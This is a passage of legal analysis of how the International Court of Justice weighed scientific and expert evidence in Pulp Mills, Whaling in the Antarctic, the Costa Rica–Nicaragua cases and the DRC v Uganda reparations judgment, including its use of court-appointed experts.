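In *Pulp Mills*, one judge asked the parties how the Court should weigh the competing reports. Argentina answered that an author should have no personal interest in the outcome and should not work for the government. It added that the judges should consider how careful, complete, accurate and clear each report was. Uruguay said that the Court should be cautious with reports from experts hired for the case and give "special weight" to those from a competent international organisation, such as the IFC. Uruguay's test would have favoured the EcoMetrix reports, which Uruguay was relying on.

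In paragraph 167 of the judgment, the International Court of Justice said it would have found the scientists more useful as expert witnesses than as counsel. It said that people who give evidence from scientific knowledge or personal experience should testify as experts, witnesses or both, so that the other side and the judges can question them. But the Court did not penalize the use of scientists as counsel, and it did not say that it had given their statements less weight.

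The *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood* was blunter, calling the practice "both unhelpful to the Court and unfair to the other Party", especially when the speakers had helped to prepare scientific reports that were in evidence. The unfairness was smaller here because both sides had done it, but the judges still lost the chance to hear either side's scientists questioned.

In paragraph 168 the Court declined to discuss in general terms which experts were more reliable or independent. It said it was responsible for deciding which facts were relevant, assessing their probative value and drawing conclusions from them, however large and complex the record. It later said it would mainly weigh the data rather than the conflicting interpretations of the parties and their experts. A judge can do that when the question is whether a reading exceeds a limit, but deciding what caused the reading requires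 interpreting the data.

### The findings, pollutant by pollutant

The Court first examined the mill's effluent. Reports by DINAMA and EcoMetrix showed that it was within the legal limits apart from a few readings. The most notable, on 9 January 2008, was 13 milligrams per litre (mg/L) of chlorine compounds, against a limit of 6. The mill's permit allowed readings to be averaged over a year, and the judges had no convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode.

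Argentina first raised its claim about dissolved oxygen, which fish need, at the hearings. It cited OSE figures with an average of 3.8 mg/L, well below the commission's minimum of 5.6. Uruguay replied that the figures were for *oxidabilidad*, the water's demand for oxygen, which should be low. Argentina had apparently misread a label, an error the judges could recognize without expert help. The Court agreed that a true average of 3.8 would have broken the standard, but it found that all of EcoMetrix's samples from February to October 2008 were above the minimum. DINAMA's average was 9.4, and Argentina's own scientific report described the levels as normal for the river.

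The claim about phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds algae, was more serious because both sides agreed that the river contained too much of it. According to Uruguay, about 19,000 tonnes enter the river each year from all sources, and the mill contributed about 15 tonnes in 2008, less than 0.1% of that total. Argentina did not dispute these figures.

Since the commission had no phosphorus standard, the Court applied Uruguay's own limits of 5 mg/L for effluent and 0.025 mg/L for river water used for purposes such as drinking and bathing. The mill's effluent averaged 0.59 mg/L in 2008, according to Uruguayan data in an EcoMetrix report. Phosphorus in the river exceeded the limit, but it had already been high before the mill opened.

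In 2005, DINAMA had already estimated that the mill would discharge about as much phosphorus and nitrogen as the untreated sewage of a city of 65,000 people. It accepted the discharge only if the company compensated for any increase above the standard. In 2008, Botnia and OSE made an agreement on treating Fray Bentos's sewage. The Court found no violation, relying on this compensation and on the mill's tiny share of the total. Cariboni (2010) argues in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* that the ruling mainly exposed how weak the rules against polluting the river were.

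The mill's share of the whole river's annual phosphorus is a poor guide to the water near the mill in a hot week when the river barely moves. This matters for the bloom of blue-green algae that appeared on 4 February 2009. Argentina blamed the mill's nutrients, citing effluent products in the algae and satellite images of chlorophyll. Uruguay replied that the bloom could have started far upstream, and that the most likely cause was extra sewage from carnival crowds in the Argentine town of Gualeguaychú. Both sides seemed to agree that such blooms depend on warmth, nutrients, and slow or reversed flow.

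The Court held in a single sentence that Argentina had not established that the mill caused the bloom. It did not explain how it assessed the effluent products in the algae, and it cited no EcoMetrix data on the bloom. Uruguay's explanation may well have been right, but a better account of the river's flow could have helped to test it. The Court's reason for setting the flow models aside did not apply to phosphorus.

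The commission did limit phenolic substances, which pulp mills and other industries can release, to 0.001 mg/L. Argentina's counsel told the judges that the river had met the limit before the mill opened and that average levels had since tripled. Uruguay cited EcoMetrix's 2006 study for the IFC. The study found that the river had frequently exceeded the limit before the mill existed, with the highest readings on the Argentine side. In DINAMA's 2009 report, readings ranged from 0.0005 to 0.012 mg/L, and most were within the limit.

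The Court found too little evidence to attribute any increase to the mill. The 2006 study is good evidence against the claim that the mill caused the first breaches of the limit. It does not settle whether levels rose afterwards, because that depends on whether the earlier and later readings were comparable. An independent chemist could have helped the Court decide whether they were.

Argentina's best circumstantial evidence concerned nonylphenols, which certain industrial detergents leave behind as they break down. In 46 measurements of river water, Argentina found the highest levels close to the mill and in the algae from the February bloom, with lower levels further upstream and downstream. Levels in the sediment near the mill also rose quickly between September 2006, before the mill opened, and February 2009. Argentina's scientists reported deformed rotifers (microscopic animals), clams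 with less fat, and hormonal effects in fish across the same area.

Uruguay denied that the mill had ever used the detergents, and filed affidavits from Botnia officials, including one dated 2 October 2009, the last day of the hearings. The Court found no clear evidence of a link with the mill. It noted Uruguay's denial and that Argentina had raised the issue only in a June 2009 report, although testing had begun the previous November. It cited no EcoMetrix data here either.

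This finding suffers most from the lack of cross-examination. A pattern of readings centred on the mill is some evidence that the mill was the source, though other nearby sources could also produce it. The company's denial came from people with an interest in the outcome, and in *Nicaragua* the Court had given little weight to statements that helped the speaker's own side. Uruguay's lawyers could have asked Argentina's scientists how they had ruled out other sources, and Argentina's lawyers could have asked Botnia's officials what they cleaned the mill with.

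The last claim was about dioxins and furans, toxic compounds that some bleaching processes produce. Argentina did not allege that the mill had exceeded any limit, but it reported low but rising levels in sediment and a high level in one sábalo, a river fish. Uruguay replied that the species migrates and that many other factories operate along the river. It also said that its tests of the mill's effluent had found levels no higher than those already in the river. The Court saw no clear evidence of a link to the mill and did not mention EcoMetrix. An expert could not have strengthened Argentina's case much, because a single migratory fish is poor evidence of where a pollutant came from.

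EcoMetrix's reports therefore helped Uruguay mainly on oxygen, phosphorus, phenolics and the general condition of the effluent. The Court used them without deciding whether the IFC's consultants were independent, although the IFC had lent money to the project and some of the data came from Uruguay. But Argentina's own oxygen measurements supported the same conclusion, and Argentina did not contest the figures for phosphorus in the effluent. The reports mattered more on phenolics, where the two sides disagreed about the state of the river before the mill.

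### The case for asking experts

Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma agreed that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties, but voted against the finding that it had complied with its other duties. In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, they argued that the Court's method was flawed because judges without expert help could not say whether a two- or three-dimensional model suited the river, how phosphorus binds to sediment, or what chain of causes leads to an algal bloom. They said the Court had asked "a few token questions", deliberated in private and returned with terse answers.

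They objected in particular to the Court's use of the burden of proof, which required Argentina to prove points that the judges could not fully understand. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves a fact in doubt. Judges who do not understand the evidence cannot tell how much doubt it leaves, so they may use the rule to decide the case too early.

The dissenters proposed two remedies, both available under the existing rules. The Court could have asked the parties to present their experts as experts rather than as counsel, so that they could be questioned. Or it could have appointed its own experts under Article 50 of its Statute and let the parties comment on their report. Al-Khasawneh and Simma preferred the second option, even though they understood it to give the parties no right to cross-examine the Court's experts. They wanted the Court to consult any experts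 publicly, not through undisclosed advisers.

They also pointed to courts and tribunals that had done better. In a maritime boundary arbitration between Guyana and Suriname that ended in 2007, the tribunal appointed an independent hydrographer, specified the points to examine and let both states comment on the report before adopting it.

The majority's position is easier to defend on some pollutants than on others. A court has to decide whether the claimant has proved a breach of the treaty, not find out what happened in the river, and on several points Argentina's case failed because of undisputed figures or its own data. Greenwood fully agreed with the Court's analysis of the evidence, and thought Argentina would have lost even if it only had to show that its claims were more likely true than not. But paragraphs 167 and 168 do not explain why the Court appointed no experts.

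Yusuf voted with the majority but thought the Court should have used Article 50. He answered the worry that experts would take over the judges' work by saying that an expert explains the facts and says whether a method of collecting data is scientifically valid, while the judges decide how much weight the facts carry. The judges can also decide beforehand which points they need help with. He compared this to a judge who asks a specialist whether a product contains what its packaging claims and still makes the decision, a comparison he borrowed from an arbitral tribunal that had ruled on a boundary dispute between Argentina and Chile in 1995. He warned that mistakes about science could damage the Court's credibility and discourage states from bringing such disputes.

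### Whether the result was wrong

Al-Khasawneh and Simma wrote that they could not assess either side's evidence. They voted against endorsing the finding, but they did not claim that the mill had polluted the river, and their vote does not show that it had. The third judge to dissent on this point, Raúl Vinuesa, whom Argentina had chosen for the case, did find a substantive breach. But Vinuesa (2010) argued, at least in part, that Uruguay's disregard for the treaty's procedures was itself a substantive breach, a legal argument that does not depend on the chemical evidence.

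Any mistake the Court made about the science would have hurt Argentina, because the judges rejected its claims for lack of proof and a better understanding of the data could only have helped those claims. Expert help was most likely to have made a difference on the algal bloom and the nonylphenols. Even there, Argentina would have had to prove both that the mill was the source and that Uruguay had failed to regulate or supervise it with due diligence. Uruguay had set limits, monitored the effluent and required compensation for extra phosphorus, so the overall result is more secure than some of the findings behind it.

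The wording of the result is harder to defend. The International Court of Justice found "no conclusive evidence" of a lack of diligence or of harm, and concluded from this that Uruguay "has not breached" Article 41. The Court could have claimed less about the river, with the same legal effect, by finding that Argentina had not proved a breach.

The judges disagreed partly about the law. The dissenters read the treaty as allowing the Court to step in before a state builds anything and to assess the risk of future damage. The majority treated the case as an ordinary claim that Uruguay had broken the treaty, so it looked at the harm Argentina could prove by 2009. If the dissenters were right, less than two years of monitoring could not have settled the matter, however well the judges understood the results.

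Appointing experts at the end of the case would not have solved every problem either. They could have told the judges which comparisons were valid, but it would have been too late to collect matching samples from both banks for 2007. The Court would have had to act early to get those samples. The mill ran for 22 months before the hearings began, long enough for both teams to sample the same places at the same depths if someone had made them agree on a plan. After the judgment, the two states set up a joint scientific committee to monitor pollution in the river.

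## Cross-examined experts and a test of reasonableness: the Whaling case

Three years after the International Court of Justice criticised the use of scientists as counsel, it heard scientists testify under cross-examination in a dispute over Japanese whaling near Antarctica. Its judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), went against Japan by twelve votes to four. The judges asked whether the number of whales Japan planned to kill made sense for its stated research, without deciding whether the programme was good science. They drew much of their answer from Japan's own documents and expert.

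### An exception for research

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which can limit catches. In 1982 the IWC voted to reduce commercial catches to zero. But Article VIII of the convention lets a member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions that government "thinks fit". It also requires permit holders to process the carcasses as far as practicable, and they may sell the meat.

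Japan at first objected to the ban, so the ban did not bind it, but it withdrew the objection in 1986. In the first season the ban applied to it, Japan started a research programme called JARPA. Over 18 years its ships killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. JARPA II, which had no end date, replaced it in November 2005. Its stated objectives were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, track changes in the boundaries between whale populations, and improve the way the IWC sets catch limits for minke whales.

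Australia sued Japan in 2010, relying on declarations in which both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and New Zealand intervened. If the research exception did not cover JARPA II, Japan had broken the ban on commercial whaling and two related rules, on factory ships and the Southern Ocean whale sanctuary. The case therefore depended on the meaning of the phrase "for purposes of scientific research".

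The IWC already had a Scientific Committee, made up mainly of scientists nominated by governments. It reviews proposed research permits but cannot block them. When its members disagree, it generally does not adopt the majority's view. In 2005, 63 of its participants declined to review the plan for JARPA II because the committee had not yet finished assessing the original JARPA.

### From written statement to cross-examination

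In October 2012, eight months before the hearings, the Court asked both sides to give details of their expert evidence by 28 December. Each side then had a month to comment on the other's list and amend its own, and Australia used that month to add a second expert. The parties exchanged their experts' full written statements, which were due on 15 April 2013, and could reply in writing by 31 May. Australia filed replies from its two experts, and Japan filed observations on those experts' statements. Opposing counsel had about ten weeks to study the first expert's evidence before he appeared.

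Australia called Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Nick Gales, chief scientist of the Australian Antarctic Program. On 27 June Philippe Sands, who had represented Argentina in *Pulp Mills*, examined Mangel, and Justin Gleeson, Australia's Solicitor-General, examined Gales. Vaughan Lowe cross-examined both for Japan, and Gleeson then questioned Gales again. Japan called only one expert witness, Lars Walløe, an emeritus professor at the University of Oslo who advised the Norwegian government on marine mammals. Lowe examined him on 3 July, and Gleeson cross-examined him. Several judges also questioned each of the three experts.

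Some of the testimony turned out to have little legal value. According to the hearing record of the International Court of Justice (2013), Gleeson asked Gales whether JARPA II met the criterion in an IWC resolution, which recommended killing whales for research only in exceptional circumstances, to answer critically important questions that researchers could not answer in other ways. Gales replied that it did not meet that criterion at all. But his answer could not establish that the criterion bound Japan, and the judges later held that Australia had overstated the legal significance of such resolutions, many of which the IWC had adopted without Japan's support.

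Walløe's evidence mattered more because some of it hurt the side that had called him. He said that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose their sample sizes. His impression was that funding had influenced those sizes, though he did not object to this. He described the plan for fin whales as "not very well conceived" and the six-year period behind the minke figures as "arbitrary". He also accepted that JARPA II could cooperate better with other Japanese research institutions. The International Court of Justice cited all of these statements in its reasoning.

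He also gave evidence in Japan's favour. He thought JARPA II had already produced valuable information and that, by his own calculations, the target for minke whales was about the right size. But he did not give the Court those calculations, so nobody could check them.

Australia's experts, Mangel and Gales, also made a concession by accepting that research can sometimes require killing whales. This made it hard for Australia to argue that killing them could never be science. But Japan did not refute Mangel's opinion that a smaller catch of minke whales could achieve nearly the same accuracy.

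The judges relied heavily on points that experts on both sides accepted, or that an expert conceded against his own side, so they had little need to decide which expert was more credible. The Court had similarly given weight in *Nicaragua* to ministers' statements that went against their own states.

No Japanese scientist who had helped design JARPA II testified, which was an obvious gap in the procedure. A judge who wanted to know what Japan had done to explore alternatives to killing whales had to ask the Japanese delegation.

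### The test in paragraph 67

Australia wanted the judges to define scientific research. Drawing on Mangel's evidence, it argued that research under the convention must have defined and achievable objectives, use appropriate methods, go through peer review, and avoid harming whale stocks. It considered killing whales appropriate only if no other method would work. Japan offered no definition of its own and replied that an expert's views cannot determine the meaning of a treaty.

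The Court refused to adopt Mangel's criteria. It thought they largely described what one expert considered well-conceived research, rather than what the convention means by research. It also declined to write its own definition.

In paragraph 67, the International Court of Justice said it would ask whether the programme involved scientific research and whether, in its use of lethal methods, its "design and implementation are reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". A programme had to satisfy both requirements. JARPA II easily met the first, because its scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data on subjects that the IWC's guidelines recognised.

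The test of reasonableness takes a state's objectives as given. The judges asked whether a researcher who wanted to know at what age minke whales mature would have good reason to kill this many whales, not whether the age was worth knowing or whether Japan had found the best way to measure it. As evidence they looked at the choice of lethal methods, the number of whales, how the researchers arrived at that number, the difference between targets and catches, the time frame, the scientific output, and cooperation with related projects. Lawyers can check most of these from plans, permits and catch records.

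The test also made it unnecessary to prove what Japanese officials really wanted. Australia argued that the research was a cover for commercial whaling, and quoted an official who said in 1983 that the government's aim was to keep whaling going "in some form or another". The Court answered that states often pursue several goals at once. An official's other motives did not rule out a research purpose, but they could not justify extra killing, because the research objectives alone had to justify the programme. A state could sell whale meat to pay for its research, but it could not raise money by killing more whales than the research reasonably needed.

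Because Japan had granted the permits, the Court expected it to explain the objective basis for that decision. This requirement mattered because most of the judges' criticisms concerned things Japan had not explained.

### Why 850 minke whales?

In its last years JARPA had an annual target of 400 minke whales, plus or minus 10%. JARPA II raised the target to 850, with the same margin, and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Japan said it needed the extra whales because the new programme was more ambitious. JARPA had made one-time estimates about minke whales, whereas JARPA II would detect changes over time and model how species compete, for instance for krill.

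The judges found that the two research plans had much in common. Japan itself had described their research items and methods as basically the same when relying on its earlier reasons for killing whales. It had also launched JARPA II a year before the Scientific Committee held its final review of JARPA, explaining that it wanted no break in the data. The judges thought this explanation undermined the larger target. If continuity was so important, Japan could have kept to the old maximum of 440 minke whales for the new programme's two-year trial phase, but its ships killed 853 in the first year.

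Next, the Court examined how Japan had calculated its targets. The number of whales researchers need depends on how small a change they want to detect and how long they are willing to wait. JARPA II studied, among other things, the share of mature female minke whales that are pregnant. The table gives some of the Japanese researchers' calculations, which assume that the share starts at 90%.

| Yearly rate of change to detect | Whales needed each year over 6 years | Whales needed each year over 12 years |
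|---|---|---|
| −1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| −1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| −2% | 348 | 45 |
| −3% | 138 | 18 |

A slow decline is hard to distinguish from chance variation in the whales caught, so detecting a decline of 1% instead of 2% takes more than four times as many whales. Doubling the period cuts the number needed each year to between a seventh and an eighth of what it was, because both the decline and the samples accumulate over time.

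Australia objected to the values Japan had put into the equation behind these figures, not to the equation itself. For pregnancy, the researchers chose a six-year period and a decline of 1% to 1.5%, which gave a range of 663 to 1,617 whales a year. With a 12-year period and a decline of 1.5%, they would have needed 87. Australia alleged that Japan had started with a target of about 850 and then picked values to produce it.

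The International Court of Justice said it was in no position to judge whether one value had scientific advantages over another. But it could check whether Japan had given reasons for its choices. Six items determined the target for minke whales. In its research plan, Japan at least partly explained its choice for one of them, the age at which the whales mature. The Court found no comparable reasoning for the other five, even though the choices consistently led to a figure of about 850.

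Japan's reasons for the six-year period also changed during the case. In its written argument, Japan said that for one of the items it needed at least three data points from each research area, and its ships visited each area only every other season. At the hearings, it first said that six years matched the schedule for reviewing JARPA II, then withdrew this and said it matched the review period of the IWC's procedure for setting catch limits. The Court did not find a six-year period unreasonable, but it found the lack of a consistent explanation "problematic".

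The plans for the other two species had a more basic fault. Japan's researchers had calculated that they would need at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a particular change in the age at which the whales mature, but they set the target at 50 of each without explaining whether they had accepted less accuracy or decided to look for a larger change. They also used a 12-year period for these species, although they planned to review the programme after six years. Walløe added that a random sample of fin whales was impossible, because most of the population lived north of the research area and Japan's ships could take only the smaller animals.

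These faults also weakened the case for the minke target. Japan had justified the increase to 850 by its plan to study competition between species. Without useful data on fin whales and humpbacks, that plan was a poor reason to kill twice as many minke whales. This is the best part of the Court's reasoning, because it relies on Japan's own calculations and very little biology.

The judges acknowledged that a lack of transparency does not prove a choice scientifically unsound. But they said the evidence should make clear why Japan needed this number when other possible numbers would have meant killing far fewer whales.

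### Alternatives, catches and results

Both sides agreed that researchers cannot examine a whale's stomach contents or internal organs without killing it, but they disputed whether the results were worth having. Australia's experts doubted that the waxy plugs in whales' ears gave reliable ages, and saw little value in more stomach samples because scientists already knew what the whales ate. Walløe disagreed. The Court treated this as a difference of scientific opinion, left it unresolved, and held that killing whales was not in itself unreasonable for the programme's purposes.

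The Court then asked whether Japan had considered killing fewer whales, which was easier to answer. Japan accepted that it had to give due regard to IWC recommendations on non-lethal methods, and it claimed to kill no more whales than it considered necessary. Australia's experts had described large advances over 20 years in tagging, tissue sampling and other techniques. One judge asked what analysis Japan had made of non-lethal methods before setting its targets.

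Japan pointed to two documents. One was a single page from 1997 on which the Scientific Committee had summarised its members' opposing views. The other was an unpublished paper about the original JARPA, from 2007, two years after JARPA II began. It described lethal methods as more desirable because they could recover the cost of the research. The Court found no evidence that Japan had ever studied whether it could combine a smaller catch with more use of non-lethal methods.

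The catches raised further doubts. Japan reached its minke target only in the first season. Its ships took 505 minkes and 551 in the next two seasons, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13. The average since the programme began was about 450 a year. They took 18 fin whales in seven seasons, ten of them in the first, and no humpbacks.

Japan blamed sabotage by anti-whaling activists and a fire aboard its main ship, and said it had spared the humpbacks at the request of the IWC's chair. The Court accepted that sabotage could have reduced the minke catch in some seasons, but pointed out that the catches of 505 and 551 came before the incidents Japan had described. Australia suggested that falling demand for whale meat was the real reason, but the Court did not adopt any single explanation.

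Japan's reaction to the shortfall mattered more. It kept the same objectives and targets year after year. When Australia asked how the research could succeed with so few whales, Japan answered that a smaller sample could still give useful results over a longer period or with less accuracy. This implied that Japan had not needed its target of 850 whales a year. Japan also argued that it could study fin whales and humpbacks without killing them, which made it harder to explain why it had planned to kill 100 of them a year.

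By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither related to the programme's objectives. Japan had also given three presentations at scientific meetings and submitted eight papers to the Scientific Committee, six of which were reports on voyages. The Court took into account that most results would come only at the end of the six- and 12-year periods, but the first six years were already over.

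The International Court of Justice found that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research, but the evidence did not show that its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its objectives. The permits were therefore not "for purposes of" research, and the Court ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more under that programme. The Court did not decide whether JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise, because it read the convention's bans as covering all whaling except aboriginal subsistence whaling and whaling that met the research exception.

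### The dissenters' case

Judges Hisashi Owada, Ronny Abraham, Mohamed Bennouna and Abdulqawi Yusuf voted against this result. Owada (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, argued most fully that the Court had taken over scientists' work. He wrote that the convention left the design of research to the government issuing the permit and criticism of it to the Scientific Committee. He thought the Court should check whether Japan had followed the required procedures, acted in good faith, and carried out something that fitted the generally accepted idea of research, and that it was "not professionally qualified" to go further.

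Owada also thought the majority had misused a test from WTO law. Under that test, a panel asks whether coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence support a state's own risk assessment, and does not make a new one itself. Japan had agreed to a test in these terms near the end of the hearings, but took it to mean that the Court should ask whether a state could reasonably regard the programme as scientific research. The majority instead asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable, which allowed a much closer examination. Owada called this a "jump in logic" and accused the majority of taking a formula meant to restrain judges and using it for the opposite purpose.

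*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014) objected that the test did not come from the treaty. Yusuf would have judged the permits by Article VIII, the IWC's rules on submitting them for review, and the guidelines for that review. He found very little precedent for the majority's approach. The Court had used reasonableness in a 1989 case about the seizure of a factory in Italy, but the treaty in that case prohibited arbitrary measures and so required a test of this kind.

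Yusuf also thought it paradoxical that a programme could be scientific research without being for purposes of scientific research. If Japan had not designed JARPA II for research, he wrote, it could hardly have done research by accident. His own approach might not have been better for Japan, though. He thought the Court should have asked whether the IWC's move towards conservation now restricted the right to kill whales for science.

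In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham* (2014), Abraham argued that the words "for purposes of" require a court to examine what a state is actually trying to achieve, so an objective test cannot be enough. He found no manifest mismatch between JARPA II's aims and its methods and did not consider the sample sizes manifestly excessive. He also thought the majority had started from a presumption against Japan. Owada, according to a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, had a similar complaint. He admitted that JARPA II was "far from a perfect programme", but thought Australia had to prove that it was unreasonable.

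The majority mainly answered that a permit's purpose "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". If it did, any government could escape the ban by labelling its whaling as research. Leaving the matter to the Scientific Committee would have had much the same effect, since the committee cannot stop a programme and often cannot agree on one. The supposed paradox is also weaker than it seems, because a state may do real research and still kill more whales than the research requires, and the extra whales are not killed for purposes of science.

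The majority also denied that it was second-guessing scientists, and on many points this is fair. It left open the value of the stomach samples and the best length for a research period. It needed no statistics to see that a target of 50 fell short of the 131 that Japan's own researchers had calculated. Owada's criticism is more convincing where the Court found that the two programmes overlapped too much to justify the new target. The number of extra minke whales needed to model competition between species is a scientific question, and the judges had no modeller of their own to ask. They avoided the question by treating Japan's failure to explain the increase as a reason to reject it.

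A state that loses because it didn't explain its decisions adequately can try again with a better explanation. The Court expected Japan to take account of the judgment's reasoning when considering any future permits, and in 2015 Japan started a new Antarctic programme with an annual target of 333 minke whales.

### Sediment from a border road

In December 2015, the Court decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, again relying on experts who were called by the parties and cross-examined. In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dug channels through wetlands claimed by both states and dredged the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua but runs along part of the border. In *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River*, Nicaragua complained that soil was washing into the river from a Costa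 Rican-built road that ran alongside it for more than 100 km.

Both sides accepted that sediment from the road reached the river, but their experts used models that produced very different estimates of the amount. The experts also disagreed about how much land was eroding and how fast. The Court saw no need to examine which estimate was scientifically valid. It noted that the road accounted for at most 2% of all the sediment in the river. Costa Rica had calculated this share using figures from Nicaragua's experts, and Nicaragua had not contested the result.

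Nicaragua argued that any measurable damage was significant harm. The judges rejected this. Because the river naturally carries a great deal of sediment, they wanted evidence that the added sediment had pushed the total past some harmful level, and Nicaragua had not provided any.

Judges can use this method to avoid choosing between rival models whenever a claim would fail even on the claimant's own figures. Its weakness, as with the phosphorus figures in *Pulp Mills*, is that a small share of a whole river's load may still do damage in one place. The Court considered some local effects separately, including small deltas along the Costa Rican bank, but found too little evidence that they had caused significant harm.

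Costa Rica nevertheless lost on another point. The Court held that Costa Rica should have assessed the road's environmental impact before building it, because a project of that size so close to the river carried a risk of significant harm. The judges could decide this from the road's length, its position and the conditions around it, without knowing how much sediment it would produce. Nicaragua had no such duty for its dredging programme because the Court found, after considering reports and testimony from both sides' experts, that the dredging did not create a comparable risk for Costa Rica.

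## Experts appointed by the International Court of Justice

The 2015 judgment left undecided the part of Costa Rica's border with Nicaragua on a Caribbean beach between the mouth of the San Juan River and Harbor Head Lagoon. Neither state had given the Court detailed information about this coast, which the sea was eroding. When the two states' maritime boundary dispute came before the Court, the judges appointed their own experts under Article 50 of the Statute, as Al-Khasawneh and Simma had urged in *Pulp Mills*.

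The Court had rarely appointed experts before. In *Le recours à des experts désignés par la Cour*, a speech to the UN General Assembly's legal committee, the Court's president counted only three earlier instances (Yusuf, 2018). Two were in *Corfu Channel*, where naval experts advised the Court. The third was in the *Gulf of Maine* case (1984), where Canada and the United States jointly nominated an expert to help plot their boundary on charts.

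### From the first letter to the judgment

The Court has to hear the parties before it appoints experts. In April 2016 it told both states that it was considering sending experts to the coast, and gave them about three weeks to reply and ten more days to comment on each other's replies. Costa Rica welcomed the idea and suggested three geographers. Nicaragua saw no need for a visit, because it thought old treaties and arbitral awards had already fixed the boundary's starting point, but it promised to help if the Court disagreed. That promise mattered because, as Devaney points out, the Court cannot force a state to let experts onto its territory.

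The Court then defines the experts' task in an order. In its order of 31 May, *Maritime Delimitation in the Caribbean Sea and the Pacific Ocean* (2016), the International Court of Justice asked two experts four questions. Where does the right bank of the river meet the sea? Which point on land is now closest to the place where an American arbitrator, General Alexander, started the land boundary in 1897? Do any sandbanks or other features between the two points stay above water at high tide? And how likely is the area to change? A geographer could answer these with very little interpretation of legal texts. The Court also stated in the order that consulting experts did not prejudge where the boundary ran.

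Two days later the Court proposed Eric Fouache and Francisco Gutiérrez, professors who specialised in landforms, and gave the parties eight days to comment. Neither state objected, and the Court appointed them by an order of 16 June 2016. The Court did not explain how it had found them.

Experts appointed in this way solemnly declare that they will be impartial, and they receive the parties' written arguments. They may also need practical help. Fouache and Gutiérrez asked for satellite images, a speedboat and two workers with hoes, picks and shovels. They wanted to see the coast in the rainy and dry seasons, so the Court postponed the hearings from December 2016 to June 2017. When a hurricane struck shortly before the first visit, Costa Rica asked for a delay, but the experts preferred to go ahead because they would learn more about how extreme weather changes the coast. Their 92-page report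 describes failures as well as results, including a search that found nothing, using iron rods that would not go more than 50 cm into the sand.

The parties can comment on the report in writing. In *Pulp Mills* the dissenters understood Article 50 to give the parties no right to cross-examine the Court's experts. Under the 2016 order, however, the two experts were to answer questions from counsel at the hearings, though neither side wanted to ask any. Costa Rica sent written comments, Nicaragua had none, and one judge put a written question, which the experts answered within three days.

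The judges may accept or reject what their experts tell them, and in this case they accepted it. Nicaragua claimed the beach partly because a channel from the river to the lagoon had once marked the border. The experts found that the channel no longer existed, and neither state challenged their assessment. In its judgment, *Maritime Delimitation in the Caribbean Sea and the Pacific Ocean* (2018), the Court reasoned that the boundary therefore could not follow the channel, and it gave Costa Rica the whole area except the lagoon and the sandbar in front of it. Because the coast is unstable, the judges also started the maritime boundary at a fixed point two nautical miles offshore and joined that point to the land by a line that moves with the coast.

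This case suited Article 50 because the experts had to describe a place that anyone could visit. Even so, they came close to a legal question. Judge Gevorgian remarked that the judgment "heavily relies" on two of their findings to conclude that the changes to the coast had made Alexander's line irrelevant. A geographer can establish that a channel has disappeared, but whether the border should stay where the channel used to be, as Nicaragua argued, is a question of law.

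### Putting a price on a war

The Court's next experts, in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), had a much harder task. In 2005 the Court had held Uganda responsible for invading the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), occupying its Ituri district, and killing and looting there. The two states then failed to agree on compensation, so the Court had to set it some twenty years after the events.

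In July 2020 the Court proposed an expert opinion on deaths, lost natural resources and damaged property. Uganda objected strongly, arguing that experts would relieve the DRC of its duty to prove its claim and that there was "no evidence for the experts to assess". The Court went ahead and suggested four people. Uganda objected to three of them, but the Court appointed all four in October. Debarati Guha-Sapir, a professor of public health, and Henrik Urdal, director of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, covered the number of deaths. Michael Nest, who had worked as an analyst of conflict minerals, covered natural resources, and Geoffrey Senogles, an accountant, covered property damage.

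The experts were able to report within ten weeks because the Court asked them to work from the case file and public documents, particularly UN reports, and not to gather evidence in the field. Both states commented, the experts replied in writing, and counsel for both sides questioned each of them at two hearings in April 2021.

The experts' instructions mixed fact and law more than the 2016 instructions did. The Court asked how much gold, timber and other resources had been "unlawfully exploited" in Ituri, and what scale of compensation was "due" for a death according to Congolese practice. The table compares the DRC's final claims with the awards.

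| Damage | Claim (US$ million) | Award (US$ million) | The Court's view of the expert evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and other harm to people | 4,350 | 225 | Not enough to establish even an approximate number of deaths |
| Property | 240 | 40 | No relevant additional information |
| Natural resources | 1,044 | 60 | Method convincing overall, but estimates for timber rougher than for gold |
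| Harm to the wider economy | 5,714 | 0 | No expert asked |

The two experts on deaths measured different things. Guha-Sapir estimated excess deaths, meaning all deaths beyond the number expected without the war, including those from disease and hunger. Her total ran into the millions. Urdal used records of people killed directly in the violence and reached a figure in the thousands. Both figures can be right, but the narrower count fits the legal test better. The DRC had to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between Uganda's conduct and the harm, and an estimate of excess deaths does not identify which of the several armies and many rebel groups in the war was responsible.

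The judges' own conclusion is hard to follow. They held that none of the material, including the experts' reports, could establish even an approximate number of deaths for which Uganda owed compensation, but then said that the evidence suggested between 10,000 and 15,000. The $225 million covers these deaths together with injuries, sexual violence, child soldiers and displaced people, so nobody can work out how much the Court awarded per death.

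Nest's report had the most influence. The Court found his approach convincing for gold, diamonds and coltan, a metal ore used in electronics, and allowed him to include coffee, which it had not asked about. For timber, it awarded less than he had estimated. Here too it gave a single sum for everything, so readers can't tell how closely it followed him on each item. Senogles's report on property had almost no effect, and the Court relied on UN reports to find that looting in Ituri had been widespread.

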